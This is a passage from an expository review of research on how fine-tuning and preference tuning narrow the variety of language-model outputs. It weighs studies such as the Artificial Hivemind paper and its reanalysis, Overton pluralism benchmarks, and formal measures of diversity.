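Format may account for some of the difference between base and tuned models. An assistant normally receives a request inside a chat template, which uses fixed markers to show where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Karouzos and colleagues cite *The Price of Format*, by Yun and colleagues (2025), for the finding that chat templates cause diversity to collapse.

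janus had noticed something similar in 2022. Questions and instructions were especially likely to produce collapse, while a prompt that imitated a Python programming session drew fairly even random numbers from text-davinci-002. Putting the same code inside a chat made the numbers much less even. The weights were the same in both cases, so the narrowing depended on the format as well as on what the model had learned. One plausible explanation is that the format works as a cue: text that looks like the SFT examples calls up the behaviour those examples taught. In that case SFT would still be the origin of the narrowing, but a test that always used the template would overestimate how much variety the model had lost for good.

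Karouzos and colleagues tested a different part of the format by making the Think models answer without writing out their reasoning. They report that this recovered no diversity. Their PRISM results support this, since the average distance between answers rose only from 0.091 to 0.102, compared with 0.408 for the base model. But on summaries of Reddit posts, the distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The share of summaries that a judge preferred to a reference summary also fell from 38% to 13%, so much of the extra variety may have come from worse summaries.

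### When fine-tuning leaves a model too varied

SFT trains a model to reproduce the distribution of its examples, so in principle it has no built-in tendency to narrow. Skobelev and colleagues made this argument precise in September 2026. They measure concentration by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to a prompt are the same:

C(π) = Σ π(a)².

The ratio R is the model's collision probability divided by that of the target, the population the model is supposed to match. R is above 1 if the model is too uniform and below 1 if it is too varied (over-dispersion).

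If people make the four arguments about cleanliness from the earlier example 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, their collision probability is 0.30. The model tuned with β = 1 has a collision probability of 0.46, so R is about 1.5. A model that made each argument equally often would have a collision probability of 0.25 and an R of 0.83. It would be too varied, because it would make the rarest argument as often as the most common one.

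Fine-tuning on a limited number of examples can err in either direction. Let p be the target distribution, q the distribution that a training run produces, and b the average difference between them, or bias. The expected ratio is then

E[R] = 1 + [variance of q + ‖b‖² + 2 p·b] / C(p).

The variance arises because each training run uses different examples, so the resulting models favour somewhat different answers. The variance and the squared bias can only make a model more concentrated. The last term is negative when the model gives too little probability to the common answers, and it can outweigh the other two. For the evenly spread model, the variance is zero, the squared bias is 0.05 and the last term is −0.10, which gives an R of 0.83.

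Skobelev and colleagues tested this on four small instruction-tuned models. Before further training, three of them answered social surveys too uniformly, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After enough fine-tuning on real people's answers, all four came close to the human level of 1 on all three surveys. On programming problems, the models' initial ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and fine-tuning moved them towards 1 from both above and below.

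These results fit the Olmo 3 findings well. If SFT brings a model's variety closer to that of its examples, a model trained on examples from two teachers will have roughly the variety of those two teachers. The narrowing in the Think line would then result from the developers' choice of examples, and a wider choice could prevent it.

But a model can have the right amount of variety and still make arguments in the wrong proportions. If a model reversed the proportions in the cleanliness example, making the most common human argument only 10% of the time, its R would be exactly 1.

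Results for survey answers also may not carry over to essays. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the collision probabilities of model and target differ by at most the square root of KL(p ‖ q), so a model that fits its target closely enough must have about the right diversity. But divergence adds up over a text's tokens, so an average of 0.01 per token comes to 4.5 over a 450-token essay. The square root of 4.5 is about 2.1, and two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing about diversity at that length. Fine-tuning on essays by many people might still preserve their range of arguments, but the theorem alone does not show that it would.

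### Why models from different companies agree

Narrowing within each model does not explain why separate models produce the same argument. Suppose half of all people make one argument and half make another, and each model comes to produce only one of the two, at random. Two models would then produce the same argument only half the time, just as two people would.

The algebra behind the formula for R gives the general rule. For models from independent training runs of the same kind,

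chance that a model repeats itself = chance that two models agree + variance.

Accidents of training increase the variance and therefore repetition, but only a shared bias can make models agree with each other more often than people do. That bias could come from web text, preference data or other models' outputs.

Shared web text is the simplest candidate explanation, since it could lead different base models to produce the same arguments most often. Two results from Kim and colleagues fit this explanation. Most of the arguments that the five models shared in the *New York Times* debates also appeared in human essays, and the models agreed less on the newest *Boston Review* forums, which they were less likely to have seen in training. Neither result shows that base models agree before post-training. Olmo 3's base model gave the equivalent of 4.6 different answers to a PRISM prompt, so shared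 text alone seems unlikely to produce near-unanimity, though it could still determine which argument later training amplifies.

Similar preference data could amplify the overlap between models' arguments. All six evaluators that Kim and colleagues tested favoured shared arguments, so companies that trained against such evaluators' scores would push their models in the same direction. Separate datasets would have the same effect if their raters had the same tastes. It is unknown whether rival companies' private preference data favour the same arguments.

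There is direct evidence that some models are trained on other models' outputs. The Olmo 3 models learned from examples by DeepSeek, OpenAI and the Qwen team, and the instruction-following models that Kirk and colleagues tested had learned from text-davinci-003. There is weaker evidence that this training makes models agree. Karouzos and colleagues compared each checkpoint's answers with one another, but not with the teachers' answers. If imitation causes agreement, a model should share more arguments with its own teachers than with equally capable models that did not teach it.

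Model outputs can also reach training data indirectly, through text that people publish. Padmakumar and He warn of a feedback loop if future models train on text like the co-written essays in their experiment, where a model wrote about a third of each essay. Examples and published essays can both carry the effects of one company's preference tuning into another company's model, so a developer who did no preference tuning could still end up with a model that makes the arguments raters elsewhere favoured.

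## The view that tuning removes poor answers and combines good ones

Much of a base model's variety is text that nobody would want, such as replies that wander off topic. If preference tuning mostly removes such text, readers lose little. Some researchers also argue that a tuned model combines the useful content of many base-model replies into one. A single reply would then contain more ideas than a base model's reply, even if asking again produced almost nothing new.

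### Longer answers that present both sides

Lake and colleagues tested both claims on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 in a 2024 paper. They used 434 short questions on controversial topics, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark. For each question, they drew five answers from the base model and five from Llama 2 Chat, the tuned version. They also tried the base model with instructions and three example answers in its prompt. GPT-4 rated the answers.

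| | Base | Base with examples | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (1 to 5) | 2.21 | 4.00 | 4.78 |
| Average length in words | 37 | 203 | 412 |
| Similarity between answers | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.36 |

Similarity here is the number of word stems that two answers share, divided by the number that appear in either. The tuned answers were about twice as similar to each other as the base model's and eleven times as long.

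GPT-4 also labelled each answer as yes, no, both or other. Most of the base model's answers took one side, while the tuned model mostly presented both and did so consistently when asked again. Lake and colleagues describe this as a shift from distributional to Overton pluralism. Comparing the replies with one another would show only a loss of variety.

However, more similar answers aren't always longer. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to the same questions were even more alike (0.45) but averaged only 98 words. GPT-4 rated their depth 3.08, compared with 4.48 for Llama 2 Chat's answers.

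### What the tuned answers left out

An answer can present both sides and still lack good points that the base model would have made. To look for such points, Lake and colleagues used a smaller set of 50 open-ended questions, many from internet forums. They compared each tuned answer with five base-model answers to the same question, using two measures of coverage. Cover-LEX is the word overlap described above, now between a base answer and a tuned one:

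Cover-LEX = |B ∩ T| / |B ∪ T|,

where B and T are the sets of word stems in the two answers. For Cover-SEM, GPT-4 judged how much of the base answer's information the tuned answer contained, from 1 (the base answer is completely new) to 5 (it is redundant). GPT-4 also rated how helpful each base answer was.

The base model's answers that had a lot of new information tended to be unhelpful, and the helpful ones mostly repeated what the tuned model's answer already contained. Lake and colleagues conclude that the tuned model loses little high-quality information.

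Cover-LEX is weak support for this because it depends on length. If a tuned answer of 400 stems contains all 100 stems of a base answer, the score is only 0.25. If the base answer had 300 stems and the tuned answer contained them all, the score would be 0.75. Short answers are often less helpful, so low coverage and low helpfulness could occur together even if no base answer contained anything the tuned answer lacked.

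Cover-SEM avoids that problem but relies on GPT-4 to judge both coverage and helpfulness. All six automatic evaluators in the newspaper study favoured arguments that other essays shared. If GPT-4 also favours common arguments, it might rate an unusual argument as unhelpful because it is unusual, and the result would look the same even if tuning had removed worthwhile arguments. The researchers generally agreed with GPT-4's ordering by quality, but they checked only a small number of its ratings.

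Llama 2 is also a small, old model from 2023, and its base version probably produced more text worth removing than a stronger one would. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compares the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. When software grouped answers that shared enough two-word sequences, ten answers from the base model formed 9.26 groups on average, and ten from the tuned model formed 3.58. According to the paper, the base model's answers were factually meaningful, not random text.

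That makes it harder to argue that the lost variety was just poor answers, but two wordings of the same answer can fall into separate groups. The questions also have correct answers, so some agreement among the tuned model's answers is desirable.

*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) compared the base and tuned versions of Llama-3-8B on open-ended requests from real users. The base version scored 3.15 times as high for diversity, and the tuned version scored 5.95 times as high for quality. A reward model measured quality, so that figure may again include a preference for common answers.

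### Counting distinct good answers

Instead of asking what tuning removed, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, counted the good answers that a user would end up with. They call their measure effective semantic diversity. For K answers to one prompt, it is

D = (number of different meanings among the valid answers) / K.

Only valid answers that don't repeat an earlier one add to the numerator. A model's good answers can therefore become less varied while its score rises, because it produces more of them.

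Suppose that before preference tuning, 20% of a model's essays on cleanliness are good, and each good essay makes one of 20 equally likely arguments. Suppose that after tuning, 90% are good, but the number of arguments falls to six. If a share g of the essays is good and each good essay makes one of N equally likely arguments, the expected number of different good arguments in K essays is N[1 − (1 − g/N)^K].

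| Essays drawn | Good arguments before tuning | Good arguments after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 12.7 | 6.0 |

With 20 essays, D is 0.18 before tuning and 0.29 after, even though the tuned model has lost at least 14 of the 20 arguments. Beyond about 36 essays, the untuned model has the higher D. Someone who asks only a few times is better off with the tuned model, particularly since four in five of the untuned model's essays would be bad. But if thousands of people asked the tuned model the same question, they would get far more than 36 essays between them, all repeating the same six arguments.

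Shypula and colleagues drew 32 answers per prompt from models in the Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They tested programming because software can check the results. Each of 108 tasks specified the form of the input but left open what the program should do with it. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input, and two programs counted as having the same meaning if all their outputs matched. They also collected stories for 100 writing prompts and used GPT-4.1 mini to rate their quality and similarity.

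The table shows effect sizes for preference-tuned models compared with SFT models. An effect size is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation of their scores. Shypula and colleagues treat effect sizes above 0.8 or below -0.8 as large.

| Change from SFT to preference tuning | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Validity or quality | +0.97 | +2.36 |
| Diversity, ignoring quality | −1.86 | −2.39 |
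| Effective semantic diversity | +0.77 | +1.54 |
| Diversity among valid answers only | −1.31 | not tested |

Preference tuning narrowed the models' output but still gave users more distinct good answers. Preference-tuned models also beat base models on effective diversity, by 1.29 for programs and 1.53 for stories. Much of the gain for programs came from reinforcement learning, and DPO alone was not significantly better than SFT. In stories, preference tuning made the wording more varied but the ideas more similar. This fits the conclusion of *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) that the effect of tuning depends on which aspect of diversity researchers measure and how they measure it.

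Some of the measured gain for programs could come from pairs of answers that contain a failure. To compare models, Shypula and colleagues replaced the simple count with an average over pairs, and their published formula treats a working program and a failing one as different in meaning. Five identical working programs and five failing ones would score 0.56, while ten identical working programs would score zero. The formula for stories multiplies the two quality scores, so it doesn't have this problem.

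The benefit also depends on how many invalid answers there are to remove. Strong models nearly always write a coherent essay when asked. Once almost every answer is valid, further tuning can raise the score only slightly by removing invalid ones, and any narrowing among the valid answers lowers it. The Olmo 3 tests are consistent with this, since the removal of errors explained most of the lost variety on one programming test but little of it on open-ended instructions.

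### Good advice and accurate prediction

Whether an answer is poor depends on what it is for. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (March 2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared the base and tuned models in 120 pairs on how well they predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in games lasting several rounds. The players divided money, haggled over a price, decided whether to trust a seller, or played repeated games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

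Each model received the rules and the history of a game up to a decision. The researchers correlated the probabilities it gave to possible next words, such as "accept" and "reject", with the players' choices. After they excluded pairs that gave unusable predictions, the base model predicted choices better than the tuned model in 213 of 235 comparisons. It also did better in most comparisons when both models received the same prompt format. Telling the models to predict a human's choice, or to adopt a selfish or emotional persona, did not eliminate the base model's advantage.

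The tuned models were better at predicting one-off decisions. They won 57 of 71 comparisons on single-round games and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. In bargaining, they won 61 to 32 on predictions for the first round but lost 82 to 4 on later rounds.

Shapira and colleagues explain this with the social-science distinction between normative theories, which set out how people should act, and descriptive theories, which set out how they do act. In one-off games, people's choices come fairly close to what game theory prescribes, with a correlation of 0.62. The tuned models' predictions were closer to those prescriptions than the base models' were (0.41 versus 0.28). In games with several rounds, people return favours, bluff and retaliate, and raters may not approve of all of that. If training favours conduct that raters approve of, it makes a model better at describing what people ought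 to do but worse at predicting what they will do. General damage from training wouldn't explain why the tuned models did better than the base models on some of the tests.

Leaving out spite does little harm when a model advises someone on a negotiation, but a journalist who wants to know why people oppose a policy needs their actual reasons, including ones that raters wouldn't endorse. The study suggests that tuning can remove accurate information about people as well as noise. It doesn't show that tuned models omit people's arguments, because every decision had only two or three options. The tuned models had also typically had both SFT and preference tuning, so the effect could come from either.

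### How many views one answer covers

A model can combine views in one reply only if the request leaves room for several. An essay usually has to defend a single position, so a model that writes the same essay every time cannot compensate by listing the alternatives. Even a reply that covers both sides can omit the rarer reasons. For example, a reply about cleanliness that argues for strict hygiene and then for relaxing it would count as "both" in the test by Lake and colleagues, but it might not mention nineteenth-century advertisers or ritual purification.

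*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, sets two standards for an answer that presents several views. Coverage is the share of people's views that the answer includes, and validity is the share of the answer's views that people hold. If people hold six views and an answer gives four, three of which people hold, its coverage is 3/6 and its validity is 3/4.

Yang and colleagues used embeddings to compare Harry Potter stories by five tuned models with passages by fans. About 97% of the models' passages fell within the range of human writing, compared with 90% of passages from a separate human sample. But the models' passages came close to only 47% of the human ones, while the human sample came close to 89%. The gap was widest for unusual passages. The passages the models missed were more likely to have characters from outside the Harry Potter universe or fragmentary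 prose. Readers might disagree about whether such writing is bad or original.

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) had people judge whether answers to contested questions represented them. They recruited 1,208 Americans, matched to the population on age, gender, ethnicity and party, and gave each three of 60 questions. Participants wrote down their own view, voted on other people's statements and rated answers from eight models. Software grouped people who voted alike, and each group was treated as a viewpoint. An answer covered a viewpoint if people in that group gave it an average of at least 4 out of 5 for representing their perspective.

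There were six viewpoints on gun control. An answer that covered only support for stricter laws (61% of participants) and a mixed position (5%) would score 2/6, or 0.33. If each viewpoint were weighted by its support, the answer would score about 0.66.

The eight models covered 0.39 of the viewpoints on average, more than the 0.169 for an answer that satisfied just one group per question. But when larger groups counted for more, the average was 0.48, below the 0.524 for an answer that satisfied only the largest group. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that members of large groups may disagree about whether an answer represents them, which makes it harder to reach an average of 4. The test is therefore stricter than checking whether an answer mentions a view, and an answer that gives a view only one sentence may well fail it.

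The eight models had a combined score of 0.687, which counts a viewpoint as covered if at least one model covered it. So the models did not all represent the same groups, although noisy ratings also have more chances to pass the threshold with eight models. The study shows that coverage is far from complete, but it included no base models, so it doesn't show whether tuning raised or lowered coverage.

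An answer that seems neutral may not cover many viewpoints. On the 15 political questions that allowed a comparison, raters in another study tended to see the models that covered more viewpoints as more politically slanted. That correlation (−0.41) is weak evidence because it comes from only seven models, but a bland centrist answer could plausibly seem neutral while representing few people.

A model that presents both sides of a moral or political question also may not do the same for a disputed fact. *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?* reports a test of four models on 1,139 factual claims that sources dispute, and none reliably acknowledged the dispute.

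### Training a model to cover more views

The usual training objective can reward breadth within an answer. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, first fine-tuned small models on answers that set out several perspectives and then summarised them. They then used reinforcement learning that kept the KL penalty but changed the reward. An answer could earn up to 1.5 points for matching reference perspectives, 0.3 for making its own perspectives distinct and 0.2 for the right format. Each reference could match only one perspective in the answer, so restating a point several ways did not raise the matching score.

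Without the small reward for distinctness, a 3-billion-parameter model's answers kept getting longer during training, apparently because padding raised the chance of a match. Including the reward made length level off and slightly improved coverage. Giving it the same weight as coverage made the perspectives only a little more distinct and substantially reduced coverage.

The trained Qwen3-8B scored 47.2 out of 100 for covering the reference perspectives. Without this training, the same model scored 27.3 when the prompt asked for several views. GPT-5.4, a far stronger model, scored 39.2 with such a prompt, so it left more than half of the reference perspectives uncovered. On an adapted version of the test by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, which used a model instead of human raters, training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.337 to 0.428, slightly below GPT-5.4's 0.441.

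The reference perspectives also limit what such training can achieve. A language model wrote the original set, people reviewed it, and Fu and colleagues then used models to remove duplicates and fill in gaps. A perspective that the models left out would earn no coverage reward. Fu and colleagues also did not test whether repeated answers became more alike, which could easily happen if one list of views earned the highest reward.

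Models also have trouble recognising how many views a text contains. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from 762 arguments for and against 100 controversial claims from the debate site Kialo. GPT-4o rewrote each argument in five ways, in the style of Reddit comments. The test measures how well models read a mixture of views, not how many views they include in their own answers.

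| Task | Best model | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the distinct opinions in a paragraph | 36.2% | 29.2% | 44.0% |
| Match a rewritten argument to its original | 85.4% | 74.8% | 90.6% |
| Identify which side a mixed paragraph favours | 76.4% | 76.4% | 85.6% |

The models are no longer current, and opinions seem hard to count, judging by the people's own score. On the 47 paragraphs that all 12 models miscounted, 71.5% of the models' answers were too high, because the models counted different wordings of one opinion as separate opinions. A judge model that made this error would overstate how varied a set of answers is. In the comparison by Lake and colleagues, the error would work against their conclusion, since GPT-4 would count rephrasings of the tuned answer as new information in the base-model answers.

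## The view that the measurements overstate sameness

Much of the evidence that models repeat themselves depends on embedding similarity, and some researchers argue that this measure makes answers look more alike than they are. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers. Developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. To compare two texts, researchers treat their lists, u and v, as arrows and calculate how closely the arrows point in the same direction:

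cosine similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

Here u · v is the sum of the products of numbers in matching positions, and |u| and |v| are the lengths of the arrows. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose an embedding had only four numbers, recording how much a text was about time, rivers, theft and oxygen. A reply that compared time to a river might get (2, 1, 0, 0), and one that compared time to a thief might get (2, 0, 1, 0). Their similarity would be 4/5, or 0.8, because both are mostly about time, even though the metaphors are different. Either reply would have a similarity of 0 to a text about oxygen alone, (0, 0, 0, 2). The numbers in a real embedding don't have such clear meanings, but replies to one prompt usually share a topic and a format, which similarly raises their similarity whatever ideas they express.

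### The Artificial Hivemind study

Jiang and colleagues made the best-known measurements of this kind. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots and chose 100 for testing. More than 70 models answered each request 50 times, and the main comparison covers 25 of these models.

The average similarity among the 50 replies was above 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and request. Across the longer list of models, the share was about 70%. It was much lower for some of the smallest models, such as the smallest version of Qwen2, at 20%, compared with 70% for the largest version. Some of a small model's variety may consist of mistakes, though.

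Replies from different models were nearly as similar as replies from the same model, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 for pairs of models in the main comparison. The average similarity was 0.88 between two replies from the same version of GPT-4o, and 0.81 between a reply from that version and one from DeepSeek-V3. Jiang and colleagues call the combination of repetition within models and similarity between them the "Artificial Hivemind".

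The similarity did not depend much on a request's exact wording. When Jiang and colleagues paraphrased 30 of the requests, replies to the original and replies to its paraphrases had an average similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.82 among replies to the original alone. The similarity also depended little on how open the request was. Jiang and colleagues asked people how many reasonable answers various requests allowed. When at least one of three people said more than 20, replies had an average similarity of 0.80, compared with 0.84 for the other requests.

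This could mean that models don't use the freedom a request gives them. It could also mean that the measure mostly reflects topic and format, which stay the same however many answers are possible. Some of the requests also leave little freedom. In about 19% of judgments, people said a request had fewer than three reasonable answers. One request asks for a paraphrase of a sentence about a web domain, and any two good paraphrases have to mean the same thing.

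### Unrelated prompts and different ideas

To judge whether 0.8 is high, we need to know how similar replies would be if models were not repeating ideas. Jiang and colleagues used pairs of replies to different requests as a baseline. In the reanalysis published in September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues repeated this comparison and found a median similarity of about 0.11 for such pairs, with only one in 2,000 above 0.8.

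Proponents of this view argue that comparing replies to the same request with replies to unrelated requests makes it far too easy to find sameness. The unrelated pair might be a blurb for an invented religion and an account of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Any two sensible replies to one request will be more alike than that, whether people or models wrote them.

A better comparison uses replies to the same request that express different ideas. Jiang and colleagues had shared replies from 43 models, which Schaeffer and colleagues sorted by idea in two ways. For 50 requests, software grouped replies whose embeddings were close together. For 15 requests, Claude Fable 5 read 100 replies per request and assigned each reply one core idea, without using embeddings.

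| Pairs of replies | Median similarity | Share above 0.7 | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | not given | 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (grouped by embedding) | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same request, different ideas (labelled by Claude) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same request, any ideas (Jiang and colleagues) | not given | 81% | 61% |

The last row comes from a test with min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, and the figures under ordinary sampling were at least as high. Same-prompt pairs therefore exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some convergence remains under their stricter comparison. They say that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same prompt, but that nobody can tell whether most of it does.

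Their figures also allow a rough estimate of how often replies share an idea. Suppose every same-idea pair scores above 0.8, and so do 20% of different-idea pairs. For 61% of all pairs to score above 0.8, at least 51% must then share an idea. If the figure for different-idea pairs is 32% instead, the minimum is 43%. The estimate is rough because the two papers' percentages come from different sets of replies, but it suggests that a large share of the pairs, perhaps half or more, repeated an idea.

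The evidence for agreement between models is weaker. The averages for pairs of models range from 0.71 to 0.82, and the low end is almost equal to the median for different ideas. A pair near that end could be producing different ideas most of the time.

Schaeffer and colleagues' comparison also has problems. Grouping replies by their embeddings and then measuring the similarity of those same embeddings is partly circular, so the labelled version is more persuasive. Dividing ideas too finely would also raise the result, because two replies with the same idea would count as different. And since models wrote all the replies, the 0.70 includes any style they share when discussing one topic. Using that figure as a baseline could hide some of the sameness that worries Jiang and colleagues.

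A single threshold is hard to defend because the typical similarity between different ideas, grouped by embedding, ranged from 0.26 for one request to 0.90 for another. It was above 0.8 for 11 of the 50 requests. Schaeffer and colleagues also tested how well similarity identifies a shared idea. A randomly chosen pair with the same idea had a higher similarity than a randomly chosen pair with different ideas about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

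Averaging the scores loses even more information, because sets of responses can have the same average similarity even if they differ in how often they share ideas. Suppose pairs that share an idea have a similarity of 0.85 and other pairs have 0.70. An average of 0.80 would then mean that two thirds of the pairs shared an idea. But if the request set a strict format, every pair could have a similarity of 0.80 with no idea in common.

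### Why a human baseline matters

Even if every label were correct, the results would not show that models are unusually repetitive. If 70% of a group of people gave the same answer and the rest each gave a different one, two people picked at random would agree about half the time, which is close to the estimate above for models. Jiang and colleagues collected people's ratings of replies but did not ask people to write any.

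The comparison of time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, so many people might choose it too. Models that favour it may have become less varied, or they may be reproducing human habits. Schaeffer and colleagues make the same point about the most striking examples from Jiang and colleagues, in which two models gave identical replies. People asked to complete "as busy as a" would often give identical replies too.

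Collecting a human baseline has become difficult. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with three prompts, but did not use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

The study's measure of how much the models' replies overlap also lacks a baseline. For each request, Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 replies from 25 models, found the 50 that were most alike and counted the models they came from, which averaged about eight. If each model gave a distinct kind of answer, the count would be one. If the models were indistinguishable, a random 50 replies would include none from a given model about 12.5% of the time, so the expected count would be 25 × 0.875, or about 22. Eight lies between these figures, but there is no figure for 25 writers who each have a varied set of ideas.

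A related problem affects Jiang and colleagues' findings about reward models, which matter for preference tuning because tuning amplifies any difference in reward. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 replies and found that reward models' scores correlated less with the average human rating among replies of similar quality. They conclude that reward models give different scores to replies that people like equally. That may be true, but the lower correlation is weak evidence for it. When human ratings barely differ, there is little variation for any score to match, so the correlation would fall even if the reward model were just as accurate. The size of the reward differences between equally liked replies, relative to β, would be more informative.

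### The metaphors about time

The study's most famous example is the request for a metaphor involving time. Jiang and colleagues reduced the embeddings of 1,250 replies from 25 models to two dimensions and plotted them. They described two clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which time is a weaver.

Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 mostly newer models for metaphors about time and 11 other topics, 50 times each. A two-dimensional plot of the replies' embeddings captured only 25% to 41% of the variation, depending on the topic and the embedding model, so replies that looked close together on the plot could be far apart in the other dimensions. Three clustering methods applied to fuller versions of the embeddings all found more than two clusters for every topic.

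However, the number of clusters depends on the method, so it is not a count of ideas. One method found 22 to 41 clusters per topic, and another found 4 to 23. The result was also less clear on Jiang and colleagues' own data, where two of the three methods found only one to three clusters in samples of 750 replies from 15 of the 43 models. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute this to the coarser arrangement of those embeddings.

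Reading the metaphors avoids these difficulties. Claude Fable 5 recorded what each reply compared time to, allowing several comparisons per reply.

| | Jiang and colleagues' replies | Schaeffer and colleagues' replies |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 2,150 from 43 models | 750 from 15 models |
| River | 90.2% | 80.5% |
| Thief or pickpocket | 4.5% | 16.4% |
| Weaver or tapestry | 3.3% | 13.6% |
| Sculptor | 1.3% | 18.4% |
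| River, among replies with one comparison | 92.0% | 85.1% |

The description of two clusters was therefore wrong for these replies, though the 43 models are not the 25 behind the original plot. But the correction makes the replies look more alike, because there was one common metaphor with many rare alternatives, instead of two common ones. When Schaeffer and colleagues kept only the replies in their own set that committed to a single metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was 1.86, lower than the 2 that two equally common metaphors would give.

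Schaeffer and colleagues stress that the alternatives already appear without special prompting, which suggests that users could find them. But most of the alternatives come from a few models. In 132 of the 750 replies, the model listed several metaphors, and 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in such lists. All the lists came from five models, none of them from OpenAI. The other ten models would usually offer a river metaphor.

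Replies that use the same metaphor can still make different points. Comparing time to a river, for example, can express that no moment can be kept, or something else about time. Claude found 49 distinct points among the river metaphors in the newer replies. Counting metaphors misses this variety, much as counting main arguments misses differences in the supporting reasons.

Time was also a favourable example for Jiang and colleagues. When Claude labelled a sample of 100 replies per topic by idea, the most common idea accounted for 68% of replies about time and 72% of those about change, but only 23% of those about nature. The average over all 12 topics was 39%. These shares may be somewhat low because Claude could not classify about a fifth of the replies.

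Newer models still have the problem that Jiang and colleagues measured. In the newer set, which includes Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average similarity between two metaphors by the same model was 0.805. Schaeffer and colleagues got the same number but dispute what it means.

### What the Hivemind paper now claims

In October 2026, a month after the reanalysis, Jiang and colleagues revised their paper. They renamed the two "primary clusters" to "primary visual clusters" and now describe them as prominent regions of a two-dimensional plot. They also acknowledge that replies to unrelated requests are not a matched baseline. In the earlier version, they concluded that developers needed to preserve variety through training, but they now call methods applied when a model is used an important part of the solution.

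With these changes, Jiang and colleagues concede much of the criticism of the plot, the baseline and the proposed remedy. They still maintain that models repeat themselves and that different models produce strikingly similar replies. They also acknowledge that embeddings may not capture the full range of creative variation.

Even if the revised paper measures the Hivemind accurately, it still does not establish which stage of training produced the sameness, though Jiang and colleagues plan to test base models in future.

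The criticism of baselines applies less to studies that follow one model through training, because they compare replies to the same prompts before and after tuning. Karouzos and colleagues measured a 75% loss of variety on contested questions after the first round of fine-tuning. The prompts alone cannot explain this loss, since the base model answered them too. But tuning also changes the length, format and relevance of replies. A base model's replies will be less similar when the model wanders off topic, so part of the measured loss may be a gain in relevance.

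### Sameness that the measures miss

The same weakness can make replies look more varied than they are. Sixteen stories about different people in different places could all open with a line of dialogue, introduce a problem and end on a quietly hopeful note. Their embeddings might be far apart because the subjects differ, and the number of distinct words would also be high.

*Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, describes this kind of sameness in creative writing. Stories became less varied in their type of opening and their emotional arc (the rise and fall of feeling), even when the models went through training designed to preserve diversity. The paper's preliminary diagnosis is that the models exploited hidden signals in the preference data, and that training then amplified those signals.

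This matters for the fixes to the training objective, because researchers have mostly judged them by how varied the words or embeddings are. The story test for DivPO, for example, counted distinct words, so a method could pass it even if every story had the same structure. Something similar may have happened in the newspaper debates, where the models' essays followed a more regular order than people's did.

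Different measures can even give conflicting results for the same texts. The Olmo 3 stories became more varied in wording but less varied in meaning. On the contradiction measure, stories by the final Think and Instruct models scored 1.12 and 1.02, just above the level at which contradictions and implications balance. Karouzos and colleagues take this as a sign that the stories remained logically distinct. Fiction meets that standard easily, because two stories with the same plot contradict each other if one hero is a sailor and the other a nurse.

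### Which criticisms apply to studies of arguments

Kim and colleagues' study of newspaper debates avoids the main objections to the Hivemind measurements. It compares models with people who answered the same questions, so the shared topic affects both groups. It identifies overlapping arguments with labels instead of a similarity threshold. Its result is an average over 195 debates, so it does not depend on one well-chosen example.

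Its main human baseline also avoids the problem that spoiled Schaeffer and colleagues' pilot, because the *New York Times* forum ended in 2018, before people could have used current chatbots to write their essays. Writers in the newest *Boston Review* forums could have used them. If some did, the human essays there may be less varied as a result, which would understate the gap between people and models.

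Schaeffer and colleagues warn that using one language model to judge the similarity of others' output is circular, because judges tend to prefer text that resembles their own. This criticism still applies to the study by Kim and colleagues, which used one Gemini model as the judge and another as one of the five essay writers. However, the judge agreed closely with hand labels on whether main arguments matched, which makes a serious error less likely.

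The level of detail affects labels for arguments as it does labels for metaphors. But it can't easily explain why people have much higher unique rates than models under the same definition of a match, unless the judge applies that definition differently to the two groups.

The most serious remaining objection is that the models' unique rate of 3.4% is based on only one typical argument per model, which can leave out much of the variety in what each model writes. For example, if each of 15 models chose the river metaphor 80% of the time, taking the most common metaphor from each would almost certainly give 15 rivers and omit every alternative.

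The debates also lack the matched sample of ordinary people that Schaeffer and colleagues ask for. Yang, Wenger and So came closer with their equal-sized human samples, but they relied on embeddings. In a stronger test, researchers would ask ordinary people and models the same contested questions, collect several answers from each model, and have people label the arguments without knowing who wrote them.

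## Whether prompts and sampling settings bring back missing arguments

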